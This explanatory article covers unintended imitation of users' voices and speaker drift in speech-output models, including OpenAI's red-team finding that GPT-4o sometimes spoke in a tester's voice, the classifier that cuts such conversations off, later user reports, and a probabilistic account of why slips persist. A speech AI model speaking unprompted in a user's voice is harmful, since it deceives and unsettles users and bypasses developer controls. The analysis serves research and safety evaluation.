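# Unintended imitation of users' voices and speaker drift in speech-output models

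## What are speech-output models, and how can their voice go wrong?

A speech-output model is an AI model that answers in spoken audio, such as the one behind ChatGPT's voice mode. In each conversation, the model is supposed to speak in one voice, called the assigned voice. In ChatGPT, this is a preset voice that users can choose from the developer's fixed list. The model usually stays in the assigned voice but sometimes slips into another, which can even be the user's own. OpenAI observed rare instances of the model imitating the user's voice while testing GPT-4o, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Whether this can happen depends on how the developer built the system.

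### Cascades and end-to-end models

The older design, called a cascaded system, chains three programs together. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), which presents an alternative, describes two well-known drawbacks of this design. The delays of the separate parts add up to several seconds, and the first step loses whatever the text does not capture, such as emotion, accent or a noise in the room. *C3* (2025), a bilingual benchmark for spoken dialogue models, also notes that cascaded systems lose intonation.

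This loss does, however, keep the system from copying the user's voice, because the synthesiser receives only text and a voice setting, not the user's audio. Some synthesisers can imitate any speaker from a short recording. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations* (Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek, 2025) used one of these, YourTTS, with half a minute of speech from each target speaker. Even a synthesiser of this kind would need a recording of the user to imitate them, and an ordinary cascade doesn't give it one.

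An end-to-end speech model takes in speech and generates speech without reducing the conversation to text alone in between. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o processes all its inputs and outputs with the same neural network. It answers spoken input in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person would. The drawback is that the user's audio is now part of the model's context, the material from which it computes its next piece of output. Moshi, the model that Défossez and colleagues built at the laboratory Kyutai, can hold about four minutes of conversation in its context.

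Some designs fall in between. Qwen3-Omni, from the Chinese developer Qwen, has a Thinker, which writes the text of the answer, and a Talker, which produces the speech. As Chen (2026) explains in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, the Talker works from both the Thinker's text and its hidden states, the internal numbers that the Thinker computes along the way. Those hidden states could in principle carry traces of how the user sounded.

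A model needs access to the sound of a user's voice to copy it, but access alone is not enough. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares models that take speech as input with cascades built around the same language model. One of the speech models, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade. The speech models in the paper retained information about the manner of speaking but did not use it in their answers.

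### From sound to tokens and back

A language model predicts the next item from a finite list. For English text, a vocabulary of some tens of thousands of word pieces is enough, but sound has no ready-made list of this kind. A digital recording is a long series of air pressure measurements, 24,000 a second at the quality Moshi uses, and predicting them one by one would be far too slow. A neural audio codec solves this problem with an encoder, which compresses sound into a much shorter series of discrete codes, and a decoder, which rebuilds sound from them. The model predicts these codes, which are called audio tokens.

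Moshi's codec, Mimi, is a good example because other developers have adopted it and several groups have analysed it. It cuts the sound into 80-millisecond frames, 12.5 per second, each covering 1,920 measurements. The encoder turns each frame into a list of 512 numbers. The codec then quantises the list by replacing it with the nearest entry from a codebook, a numbered table of 2,048 stored patterns, and keeping only the entry's number.

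One entry is too coarse to rebuild a voice, so the codec uses several codebooks, each of which encodes the error left by the one before. To illustrate with a single number, suppose the value to store is 7.3 and the first codebook holds 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves an error of 2.3. If the second codebook holds −2, 0 and 2, the nearest entry is 2, and the error shrinks to 0.3. Moshi uses eight codes per frame, so a second of speech becomes 100 tokens. The released version of Mimi has 32 codebooks. Chen compared the internal tables of Qwen3-Omni's Talker with Mimi's and found that the Talker predicts the first 16.

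Mimi departs from this scheme at its first code. Défossez and colleagues wanted one code per frame to represent the language rather than the sound, because models that predict such codes produce more intelligible speech. They therefore trained the first codebook to match the output of WavLM, a network that had learned general features of speech from unlabeled recordings. The other seven codebooks run as a separate chain in parallel, and the decoder adds the two results. The researchers call the first code "semantic" and the rest "acoustic". Roughly, the first code carries mostly what the speaker says, and the others carry more of how the speech sounds.

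Later work complicates that picture. The term "semantic" is a misnomer. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, compared the codes for synonyms such as "big" and "large" with those for near-homophones such as "accept" and "except", and found that Mimi, like the three other codecs they tested, represents the sounds of words far better than their meanings. Information about speech sounds is also not confined to the first code. Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, measured how much knowing a code reduces uncertainty about which speech sound is being uttered. The reduction was 84% for the first codebook and between 56% and 67% for the other seven. These figures are inflated because the test used only two sentences, read by 58 and 55 speakers, and even randomly shuffled first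 codes scored 22% to 29%. Even so, it is clear that the other seven codebooks carry information about speech sounds, though less than the first.

The speaker's identity is just as spread out. In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) examined SpeechTokenizer, the codec from which Mimi's developers took the idea of a language-like first code. With 24 speakers, recordings of the same person barely clustered in the first codebook, clustered strongly in the fourth and clustered more loosely in the eighth. In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt speech from the first few codebooks of 17 codecs, including Mimi, and ran automatic classifiers on each rebuilt version and the original recording. They then counted how many codebooks it took for the two results to agree almost as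 well as they did with every codebook in use. On average, the speaker's sex needed the fewest codebooks. Age and voice quality (such as huskiness or nasality) needed many more, and accent and emotion fell in between. A developer therefore could not keep a model's voice constant by fixing one particular code.

Generation runs the codec in reverse. At each step Moshi's main network processes everything in the context, the user's frames and its own, and condenses it into a summary. A smaller network then chooses the codes of the next frame one at a time. In symbols, it estimates

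P(code *k* of frame *s* | all earlier frames, codes 1 to *k* − 1 of frame *s*),

which is a probability for each of the 2,048 entries, and draws one of them at random according to those probabilities. Before the audio codes it also predicts a piece of text, which keeps the language coherent. Mimi's decoder turns the finished frame into 80 milliseconds of sound, the frame joins the context, and the next step begins. No separate setting in this loop fixes the voice. What a listener recognises as Moshi's voice is a regularity running through thousands of codes, and it lasts for as long as the model gives high probability to codes that continue it.

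Those probabilities come from training, which has two broad phases. In pre-training, the long first phase, a model learns to predict a very large and mixed body of material, which for Moshi included seven million hours of audio. In post-training, which is shorter, developers use selected examples to teach the model how to behave, including whose voice to use. Moshi is also a full-duplex model, meaning that it listens and speaks at the same time, so it keeps the user's audio and its own in separate streams.

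### Measuring whether two voices match

To study wrong voices in any number, researchers need a way of comparing voices without a person listening to every clip. They use speaker embeddings. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers, typically 192 or 512 of them, that a neural network computes from a recording. The network's developers train it so that recordings of the same person yield similar lists whatever the person is saying. To compare two lists **a** and **b**, one takes the cosine of the angle between them:

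cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖).

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' lengths. The result, called speaker similarity in this field, lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a voice embedding has only three numbers. The assigned voice is (4, 3, 0) and the user's voice is (0, 3, 4), both of length 5, so their cosine similarity is 9/25, or 0.36. The model then produces a sentence whose embedding is (1, 2, 2), of length 3. Its similarity is (4 + 6 + 0)/15 = 0.67 to the assigned voice and (0 + 6 + 8)/15 = 0.93 to the user's voice. A researcher looking for imitation would flag this sentence because it is closer to the user's voice than to the assigned one.

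A similarity score of 0.93 is the cosine of an angle of about 21 degrees, not a 93 per cent match between voices, and what counts as a high score varies between embedding models. Kunešová and colleagues ran recordings of 24 Czech radio speakers through four models and averaged the scores between different people. Converted from distances to similarities, these averages ranged from 0.15 to 0.65 depending on the model. A score of 0.65 is therefore average for two different people on one model. On another, ECAPA-TDNN, it would point to the same person, because two recordings of the same person averaged 0.72 and the most similar other speaker averaged only 0.41. Interpreting a score requires knowing which model produced it and how same-speaker and different-speaker pairs score on that model.

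*Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding similarity scores with listeners' ratings of how alike pairs of different speakers sounded. Across 35 combinations of network and training method, how accurately a system could tell whether two recordings came from the same person was almost unrelated to how well its scores agreed with the listeners' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect). Changing only the training objective of one network raised its agreement from 0.11 to 0.41, while its error rate at recognising speakers stayed at 1.47 per cent. Embeddings are therefore more reliable for deciding which of two people a voice belongs to than for measuring how much it sounds like one of them. Tests for imitation mostly need to identify the voice, but claims about how convincing a copy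 would be to the user's family depend on how similar it sounds.

### Imitation, switch and drift

These tools make it possible to distinguish three failures. In unintended voice imitation, the model speaks in the user's voice without being asked to. In a voice switch, the model's voice changes abruptly to another speaker's. The new voice may be the user's, in which case the switch is also an imitation, or it may be another preset or the voice of someone outside the conversation. In speaker drift, the voice moves away from the assigned one in small steps, until the end of a long answer no longer matches the beginning.

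The distinction matters for measurement because a test for one failure can miss another. Suppose that in the example above the model had switched to a third voice with the embedding (4, −3, 0). Its similarity is 0.28 to the assigned voice and −0.36 to the user's. Both are poor matches, but a test that only checks which is nearer would record no fault, because the assigned voice scores higher. Detecting a third voice requires a minimum score against the assigned one. Detecting drift requires scores at successive times, say 0.80 in the first minute, 0.71 in the third and 0.60 in the fifth. Even then, drift and a switch can be hard to tell apart, since an embedding needs a few seconds of speech and a change in the middle of those seconds will look like a voice halfway between. OpenAI separated some of these cases when it tested its safeguards for GPT-4o, using test material that included clips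 in the model's other preset voices and clips in which the model had taken a voice from its prompt.

A change in speaking style can be mistaken for a change of speaker. People whisper, shout and put on accents, and speech-output models can do the same on request. Défossez and colleagues gave Moshi the voice of an actor who recorded more than 70 speaking styles, and Moshi's training dialogues include users asking it to sound angry or talk like a pirate. A user who hears a calm voice turn into a pirate's may well report a new speaker.

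Accent is the harder case because listeners and embedding models can disagree about whether two voices match. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The 67 listeners judged the accented speakers' clones to be less like the originals than the standard speakers' clones were. Five embedding models showed no such difference once the researchers allowed for how much each speaker's own recordings vary. If a speech-output model lost its accent halfway through a conversation, the user might likewise report hearing a different person while the similarity score barely changed.

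## What did OpenAI report about GPT-4o, and has it been reported since?

OpenAI came across the imitation while preparing GPT-4o's voice mode for release. From early March to late June 2024, successive versions of the model were tested by more than 100 external red teamers, people recruited to provoke a model into misbehaving. Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. OpenAI asked them to look for new risks, especially those from speech input and output, and impersonation was one of the topics.

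The testing had four phases. In the first, 10 people had single-exchange conversations with early versions of the model. In the second, 30 people tried versions with the first safety measures, and in the third, 65 held longer conversations with versions close to release. Testers in these three phases used an internal tool. Testers talked to the model in real time only in the fourth phase, when 65 of them tried the final candidates through ChatGPT's iPhone app.

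At some point in this period, the model produced what OpenAI called "rare instances" of speech in the user's voice. OpenAI did not publish how many cases there were, or out of how many conversations. It also did not say which versions of the model produced them. The failure would matter much less if it occurred only in the untreated versions of March than if it occurred in the final candidates of June. "Rare" is also hard to interpret for a product with so many users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation. If a tenth of them had one spoken conversation a week, a fault in one conversation in a million would occur about 15 times a week.

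OpenAI published one recording, with a caption that describes the model bursting out with "No!" and then continuing the sentence in a voice that sounds similar to the red teamer's. The German technology site heise gave a slightly different account the following week in *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests*, where the model answers the tester's sentence with a firm "No!" and goes on in the tester's voice. OpenAI claimed only that the voice was similar and gave no speaker similarity score, so the public has to judge the likeness by ear.

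OpenAI's caption leaves room for two readings of the clip. The model may have been answering the tester in the wrong voice, or it may have been continuing the tester's sentence, taking over both the tester's voice and the tester's side of the conversation. The clip is a voice switch and an unintended imitation on either reading.

### Noise, coughs and a footnote

OpenAI released the system card as a web page and as a paper. Both describe the imitation in the same words, but only the web page has a footnote in which OpenAI wrote that it had correlated some of the cases with short, often inaudible messages from the user. People produce such messages in noisy places, for example when they use the voice mode hands-free while driving, or when they need to cough. OpenAI added that spoken conversations have more turns than typed ones, and that more of those turns are truncated or malformed.

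That may be why the press disagreed about whether OpenAI had explained the behaviour. Heise reported that OpenAI gave no reason for the case in the clip, which is correct because the footnote covers only "some instances" and does not mention the recording. Other outlets credited OpenAI with a full explanation. Slashdot's *OpenAI Finds That GPT-4o Does Some Truly Bizarre Stuff Sometimes*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, attributes the mimicry to the model's difficulty with distorted speech. Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model emulates the user's voice in a noisy background* likewise attributes it to the model's difficulty understanding the user over the noise.

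Both outlets claimed more than OpenAI had. The footnote links imitation to nearly empty messages. Noise can produce such a message, and so can a cough in a quiet room. If imitation depends on the message being nearly empty, someone who speaks loudly and at length in a busy café may be at little risk.

A correlation in "some instances" is also weak evidence unless we know how common short messages are. Suppose 40 out of 100 imitations followed a short message. If 40 per cent of all messages were short, imitation would be no more likely after a short message than after any other. If only 4 per cent were short, it would be 16 times as likely. OpenAI did not publish the share of imitations that followed short messages or the share of all messages that were short.

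Ars Technica suspected that background noise caused the imitation, according to heise, which compared the effect to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input to override the developer's. On this view, birdsong or traffic could accidentally make the model ignore its assigned voice. The comparison is right that incoming sound can outweigh the developer's choice of voice, but background noise doesn't contain the instructions that prompt injection relies on.

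A later statement by OpenAI suggests a more ordinary way that noise could produce malformed messages. When it introduced GPT-Live in 2026, OpenAI explained that the older Advanced Voice Mode, which ran on GPT-4o, had relied on silence to detect the end of a user's turn. A brief pause or some background noise could register as the end of the turn, and the model would start talking too early. This would split a user's speech into fragments much like those in the footnote. OpenAI was explaining why the old voice mode interrupted people, and did not itself connect this behavior to the malformed messages.

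Most of OpenAI's tests in 2024 were unlikely to detect the problem. OpenAI reused existing text tests by having a speech synthesiser read the questions aloud, and it usually scored only the words of GPT-4o's answers. It acknowledged that synthetic questions might not capture background noise or people talking over each other, and that a transcript would not reveal an answer in an unexpected voice. OpenAI examined the sound itself only in its tests of voice generation.

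### A weakness that stayed in the model

OpenAI wrote in its report on GPT-4o that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model". The company had trained the model on answers in the preset voices, and it ran a separate output voice classifier that ended the conversation when the voice was wrong. With that classifier in place, OpenAI called the remaining risk minimal.

Some coverage lost this distinction. Windows Central wrote that the issue "no longer riddles the model", while Slashdot more accurately described a "system-level mitigation". OpenAI had warned that its safeguard might cut off too many harmless conversations in languages other than English, but heise instead reported a higher risk of imitation in those languages.

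The number of users who report hearing their own voice will understate how often the model starts to imitate someone, perhaps by a lot. When the classifier works, a user whose voice the model starts to copy will mostly notice that the conversation has ended, and may blame a bad connection.

### What developers have disclosed since

OpenAI has released several generations of speech models since GPT-4o, and its announcements mostly treat voice copying as something a malicious person might attempt. In *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025), which announced a model for companies that build their own voice assistants, OpenAI gave the subject one sentence, saying that preset voices help prevent malicious actors from impersonating others. It did not discuss unintended imitation, such as a model slipping into a user's voice after the user coughs. For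 details of its safety work, it referred readers to its October 2024 announcement of the Realtime API's test version.

OpenAI released the successor, GPT-Realtime-2, in May 2026. The safety section of OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) covers harmful content, spam, deception and the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI, but contains nothing about voices. The same release increased the model's context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, which leaves room for much more of the user's speech. A developer could test whether this makes imitation more or less likely and publish the results.

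OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) is the most informative of the later documents. It covers GPT-Live, the model that has powered ChatGPT's voice mode since July 2026. Internal and external red teamers attacked the model without its surrounding safeguards, first before it had received any safety training and then in two further rounds as OpenAI improved it. They tested topics including impersonation and disturbances in the audio. OpenAI reported that voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default" in the early tests.

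This is encouraging because it concerns the bare model, which was the weak point in 2024. It is less clear what the testers tried. The obvious test for impersonation is to ask a model to speak like a particular person, but a model could refuse every such request and still drift from its own voice after a garbled message. OpenAI does not say whether anyone checked for that. The scores in the GPT-Live card cover disallowed content, such as sexual material, and emotional reliance on the model. The card has no equivalent of the figures OpenAI published for GPT-4o on how well its classifier recognised a wrong voice.

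In the launch announcement, OpenAI also promised safeguards that prevent GPT-Live from imitating "a real person's voice". Taken literally, this covers users, but OpenAI didn't describe the safeguards or say how often they activate. Unlike GPT-4o, GPT-Live is a full-duplex model, so it doesn't have to wait for a turn to end. If fragments of turns did trigger the imitation in GPT-4o, the new design might have removed much of the cause, though OpenAI has not claimed this.

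Other companies gained access to the model in September. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) advertises better handling of background noise and silence, more voices, and custom voices for customers whose requests OpenAI approves. It does not mention the user's own voice. OpenAI does not report in any of these announcements that it has removed the weakness it acknowledged in 2024 or seen the behaviour again.

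Google has been more open about unstable voices, at least for one product. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* lists known limitations of Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, a model that translates speech as people talk. Its output voice can shift after long pauses, change gender, or get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. Google does not say whether the voice ever switches to the user's. Unlike an assistant, the model may not have one assigned voice to keep, because listing a stuck voice as a limitation suggests that the output voice should change with the speaker.

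For the limitations of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which does hold conversations, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the model card of another model, Gemini 3 Pro.

### Users who heard themselves

A few users have publicly described the experience. The clearest case is *Advanced voice mode cloned my voice and replied to itself as me*, an undated thread on OpenAI's community forum. Its author had read about the test results "some months ago", which places the post well after August 2024. The author wrote that ChatGPT answered itself in the author's voice a minute and a half into a recorded conversation. Another user replied that the same thing had just happened to them, and that the voice had said something they had never said. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI's classifier did not react quickly enough in either conversation. The thread's title also fits one reading of OpenAI's clip, in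 which the model takes over the user's side of the conversation.

Developers have reported the behaviour too. The forum thread *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling* is mainly about another fault, in which OpenAI's model spoke whole passages that were missing from the transcript. In one example, it switched from Russian to Japanese partway through. One developer reported that the transcripts were perfect but the audio went wrong after a few seconds, and that the model sometimes mimicked the user's voice. A company that monitors only the text of its voice assistant would miss these faults.

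Another participant in the thread, who had never reproduced the fault, suggested that blank audio sent at odd times or very low-quality recordings might confuse the model. This resembles OpenAI's footnote, but the participant was guessing at the cause of the stray speech, not of the copied voice. OpenAI made a new version of the model the default in June 2025, and one participant who was asked about it had seen no such nonsense from it so far.

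The one report about Google's Gemini is second-hand. According to *Gemini's Voice Glitch*, a post on the blog of the software vendor Workalizer, a user wrote on Google's support forum that Gemini had abruptly switched to a perfect replica of their voice. The user said that the written text lost spaces between words at the same time, and that Gemini returned to its usual voice once they pointed out the change. An expert on the forum replied that a fault in the app's echo cancellation or audio buffer had almost certainly played the microphone's signal back to the user.

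An echo of this kind is a serious alternative explanation to imitation. The two can often be distinguished by the words, because an echo can only repeat what the user has said. The second ChatGPT user heard a sentence they had not spoken, so an echo cannot explain that case. Workalizer does not report what the Gemini user heard, so that case could be either.

ChatGPT users who save the audio of such an incident in a supported format can now also check it for a watermark. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced that supported audio from GPT-Live contains SynthID, an inaudible watermark, and that its public verification tool can detect it. Finding the watermark in the passage with the copied voice would be strong evidence that the model had generated that passage. A missing watermark would be weaker evidence that the model had not, since some recordings, such as one made with a second phone, might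 not preserve it.

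## Why would predicting the next piece of audio lead a model to speak as the user?

Before speech models are trained as assistants, they are pre-trained to predict what comes next in ordinary recordings. When someone in a recording is talking, what comes next is usually more of the same person's speech, so a model that slips into the user's voice may be doing what it learned in pre-training. Experiments support parts of this explanation well, but it doesn't explain why the model would keep using the user's voice after the user's turn ends, since the voice in a recorded conversation changes at that point.

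### The training objective

Write a recording as a series of audio tokens, x₁ to x_T. A model that predicts one token at a time gives the whole series the probability

p(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which multiplies together the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to make this product as large as possible for real recordings. In practice, developers minimise the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the product:

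L = −∑ₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

When the loss is computed with base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. A token adds one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if the model gave it 1/1,024.

The formula has no term for the speaker, but a model cannot reach a low loss without in effect working out who is talking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 codes are equally plausible as the next token for the person now speaking, and 160 are equally plausible across all the voices in the training data. A model that has inferred the voice can give each of the 10 codes a probability of 1/10, for a loss of 3.3 bits. A model that ignores the voice has to spread its probability over all 160 codes, for a loss of 7.3 bits. This four-bit difference recurs at every token that depends on the voice, many times a second.

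The speaker's voice is also one of the easiest things to predict, because it rarely changes. At Moshi's 12.5 frames a second, a ten-second turn has 125 frames, and 124 of them are followed by another frame from the same speaker.

Developers can weaken this pressure without removing it. Défossez and colleagues weighted each language-like first code 100 times as heavily as an acoustic code in Moshi's loss. The acoustic codes together make up only about 7% of the loss weight on audio, yet Moshi can still generate a wide range of voices.

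### Continuing a voice and cloning it

Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022) showed in *AudioLM* that a model trained only to predict audio can continue speaking in the voice it is given. They trained the model on 60,000 hours of English speech without transcripts or speaker labels. They then gave it three seconds of speech from people who were not in the training data, and it generated the next seven seconds. A separate classifier that could distinguish 291 speakers attributed 92.6% of the continuations to the person in the prompt.

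A control experiment showed that the voice came mainly from the acoustic tokens supplied to the model. When the researchers supplied only the tokens that mostly carry the language and had the model generate the acoustic tokens itself, the words stayed the same, but the classifier picked the original speaker only 3.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% by chance. In a further version, which predicted acoustic tokens alone, the continuation kept the speaker's voice but the words became something like babble, so keeping a voice seems to be easier for such a model than producing meaningful speech.

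The model also continued the room's echo and the background noise, because it had learned to continue all of the sound, including the voice.

A few months later, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used continuation to clone voices. Its system, VALL-E, takes a text to read and a three-second recording of the voice to copy. One network predicts the first code of each frame, and another fills in the remaining seven. The researchers trained the first network on next-token prediction without marking any part of a recording as a voice prompt, so any stretch of audio acts as a prompt for whatever follows it.

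VALL-E's output had an average speaker similarity of 0.58 to the recording it was given, compared with 0.34 for the older synthesiser YourTTS and 0.75 for two real recordings of the same person. When Wang and colleagues withheld the recording from the network that predicts the first audio code, similarity fell to 0.24, even though the other network still received it.

On a second set of speakers, longer recordings produced closer copies, with similarity rising from 0.38 for three seconds of speech to 0.48 for ten. Some of that gain comes from the measure itself, because the score for real recordings of the same people also rose, from 0.55 to 0.62. In a long conversation, a user provides far more than ten seconds of speech.

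Voice cloning and continuation thus rely on the same ability. *MOSS-TTSD* (2026), which presents a system for generating spoken dialogue, notes that synthesisers of this type "naturally support voice cloning by continuation". By default, the system combines continuation with training on explicit examples of cloning.

OpenAI relies on the same ability to give GPT-4o its assigned voice. During post-training, the system message, which holds the developer's instructions, contained a sample of the voice the model should use. OpenAI described the voices in ChatGPT's voice mode as a harmless use of this capability, which can also copy a person's voice from a short clip. Removing the ability entirely would prevent GPT-4o from speaking in its assigned voice. If the sample is also present when people use the product, the context contains two voices the model could continue, the sample's and the user's.

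However, a model can only copy what its tokens preserve. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, compares how well different tokenisers preserve a voice when they encode and rebuild a recording. For English, the similarity between the rebuilt and original voices was 0.85 with Xiaomi's own tokeniser, 0.74 with Mimi and only 0.12 with the one from the spoken chatbot GLM-4-Voice. A model that receives the user's speech only as GLM-4-Voice's tokens has very little of the voice to imitate.

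### Why the voice should change after a turn

The argument so far is incomplete, because speech models don't answer every question in the user's voice. They would if they simply continued the last voice in their context.

In a recorded interview, the voice that follows a question usually belongs to someone else, so a model that predicts audio well gives a new voice high probability at that point. Xiaomi's model was pre-trained on more than 100 million hours of audio and can continue a recording as a debate or talk show with several speakers, which it couldn't do if it always continued the last voice. Post-training then narrows the possible new voices to the assigned one.

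At the start of an answer, then, prediction favours the user's voice only if the model fails to register that the speaker has changed. The chance of the user's voice is a mixture of two cases:

P(user's voice) = P(user is still talking) × P(user's voice | user is still talking) + P(assistant has begun) × P(user's voice | assistant has begun).

Every probability here also depends on the context so far. The following table uses invented numbers to compare a turn that ends clearly with one whose ending is blurred by noise.

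| | Clear ending | Blurred ending |
|---|---|---|
| P(user is still talking) | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| P(user's voice, if the user is still talking) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| P(assistant has begun) | 0.999 | 0.8 |
| P(user's voice, if the assistant has begun) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| **P(user's voice)** | **0.0011** | **0.198** |

The blurred ending makes the user's voice about 180 times as likely. The model is equally good at keeping its assigned voice in both columns, so all of the difference comes from uncertainty about whose turn it is. This would fit OpenAI's remark that some imitations followed short, often inaudible messages, because a sound such as a cough gives a model little evidence that anyone has finished a turn.

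The mixture also affects what the model says. If the slip comes from the case in which the user is still talking, the model should say something the user might have said next. If the model has begun its own answer but uses the user's speech as a voice prompt, it should say an assistant's words in the user's voice. OpenAI's clip could be an example of either case.

### Why a slip keeps going

Hardly anyone would notice a single wrong frame, which would last 80 milliseconds. But each frame the model generates becomes part of the context it uses to predict the next one.

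Take the clear ending from the table, and suppose that the unlikely happens and the model produces one frame in the user's voice. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user is still talking becomes

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91.

Before the slip, the context makes the odds 999 to 1 that the assistant is speaking. One frame later, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the user is speaking, so the next frame will probably be in the user's voice too. With the blurred ending, that probability rises to 0.9996.

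A real frame is too short to identify a voice this clearly. If each frame favoured the user by only ten to one, three frames, or about a quarter of a second of audio, would bring the odds to roughly even. The same feedback lets small errors add up over a long answer, but here one short run of frames that happen to sound like the user is enough to change the voice.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form of this error. In its example, one box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns to predict what happens. When the model has to choose for itself, it doesn't know where the prize is and picks a box at random. But in its training data, the opened box always contained the prize, so the model treats its own guess as evidence and predicts a prize with certainty,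 when the real chance is one half.

To predict the next piece of audio, a speech model has to infer who is talking. In the training recordings, a frame in someone's voice meant that this person was speaking. If the model accidentally generates a frame in the user's voice, it therefore continues as if the user were speaking.

Ortega and colleagues prove that the error disappears if the model stops treating its own choices as evidence about the hidden fact. This solution is awkward for a speech model because its earlier frames also help keep its voice steady. The error also disappears if the model can observe the hidden fact directly, for example if the input reliably shows who is speaking.

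Training a model on its own spoken answers may also shorten its slips into the user's voice. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports a test with a simulated padlock whose code was partly random, so the model could not learn all of it from recorded games. The model tended to treat its own guesses as evidence, and fine-tuning it on its own attempts reduced this tendency. The test did not involve speech, so it offers only weak support for using the method in speech models.

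### Rare slips in long conversations

Because the model draws its codes at random, even a very unlikely slip will happen eventually. Suppose a slip has a chance of 0.0001 of starting in any given frame. Ten minutes of output at 12.5 frames a second is 7,500 frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of at least one slip is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁷⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53.

A ten-second clip from the same model would include the start of a slip only about 1.2% of the time, so short tests can make a model look much safer than it is in long conversations.

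The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because if the mixture argument is right, most of the risk lies at the points where the speaker should change. If the model begins 40 answers in those ten minutes and can start speaking as the user only in the first frame of each, a chance of 0.0001 per answer gives only 0.4% for the whole conversation. Reaching 53% would take a chance of about 1.9% per answer. The risk would then depend more on the number of turns than on the number of minutes, so a quick back-and-forth would be riskier than one long story.

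### One sequence or separate streams

How easily a model confuses the speakers depends partly on how its developer arranges the conversation. The simplest arrangement puts the user's and the model's tokens in one sequence, in alternating turns. The same codes represent both speakers' audio, so the model needs special tokens, called role markers, to show where each turn begins.

A role marker identifies the speaker, which is the hidden fact in Ortega and colleagues' argument. Once the assistant's marker appeared, a model that relied on it completely would give zero probability to the user still talking, however noisy the recording. But models usually learn to use these markers in post-training, after far more pre-training on recordings in which only the sound showed who was speaking. The software can also misplace a marker by mistaking a pause for the end of a turn. It then inserts the assistant's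 marker while the user is in the middle of a sentence, so the marker conflicts with the sound. Défossez and colleagues make the related criticism that single-sequence designs depend on properly separated turns and have trouble when people talk over each other.

Moshi handles both speakers' audio at every step rather than dividing the conversation into turns. Each step has 17 tokens: one for the text of Moshi's own speech, eight for its own audio and eight for the user's. An audio token's position among the 17 always shows whose sound it is. During training, Moshi learns to predict all 17. In use, it keeps the predictions for its own side, discards those for the user's audio and takes in the user's real audio instead.

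This removes one cause of confusion, but the user's voice could still appear in Moshi's stream. For the million steps of Moshi's pre-training, all the speakers in a recording shared one stream, and only the remaining 140,000 steps used two. For most of those 140,000 steps, the researchers split ordinary recordings into two streams using software that identified who was speaking when. Wherever the software made a mistake, the voice within a single stream would have switched in the training data. The main network also adds the 17 tokens together at each step before processing them, so the user's voice enters the internal state used to generate Moshi's next frame.

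In the last stage of training, Moshi always had the same actor's voice while the user's voice varied at random. Défossez and colleagues concluded that this was enough to make Moshi very unlikely to speak in any other voice.

A full-duplex model also has to keep switching between listening and speaking, and it can switch late. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) translated the hidden states of one such model, PersonaPlex, into the tokens they would predict. Its middle layers predicted the user's next words while the user was speaking, and the model's own output while the model was speaking. After the user said "explain their", for instance, these layers predicted "pro", and the user's next word was "pros".

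When a user interrupted, the layers took about 0.6 seconds to change over. PersonaPlex often missed the start of what the user said, and its share of correct answers fell from 49% to 28%. Chang and colleagues raised that share to 45% by adding a correction to the hidden states at the moment of interruption.

These results support one part of the mixture argument because they show that a model's internal predictions can lag behind a change of speaker. However, PersonaPlex kept predicting its own speech when it should have been listening, whereas a model that imitates the user would have to keep predicting the user's speech when it should be speaking. In the ordinary conversations that the researchers analysed, predictions of the user's speech faded quickly after the user finished. The last layers, which are closest to the output, favoured the model's own speech throughout. The analysis also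 used only the first audio code, which carries more information about the words than about the voice.

### What a model's hidden states reveal about the user

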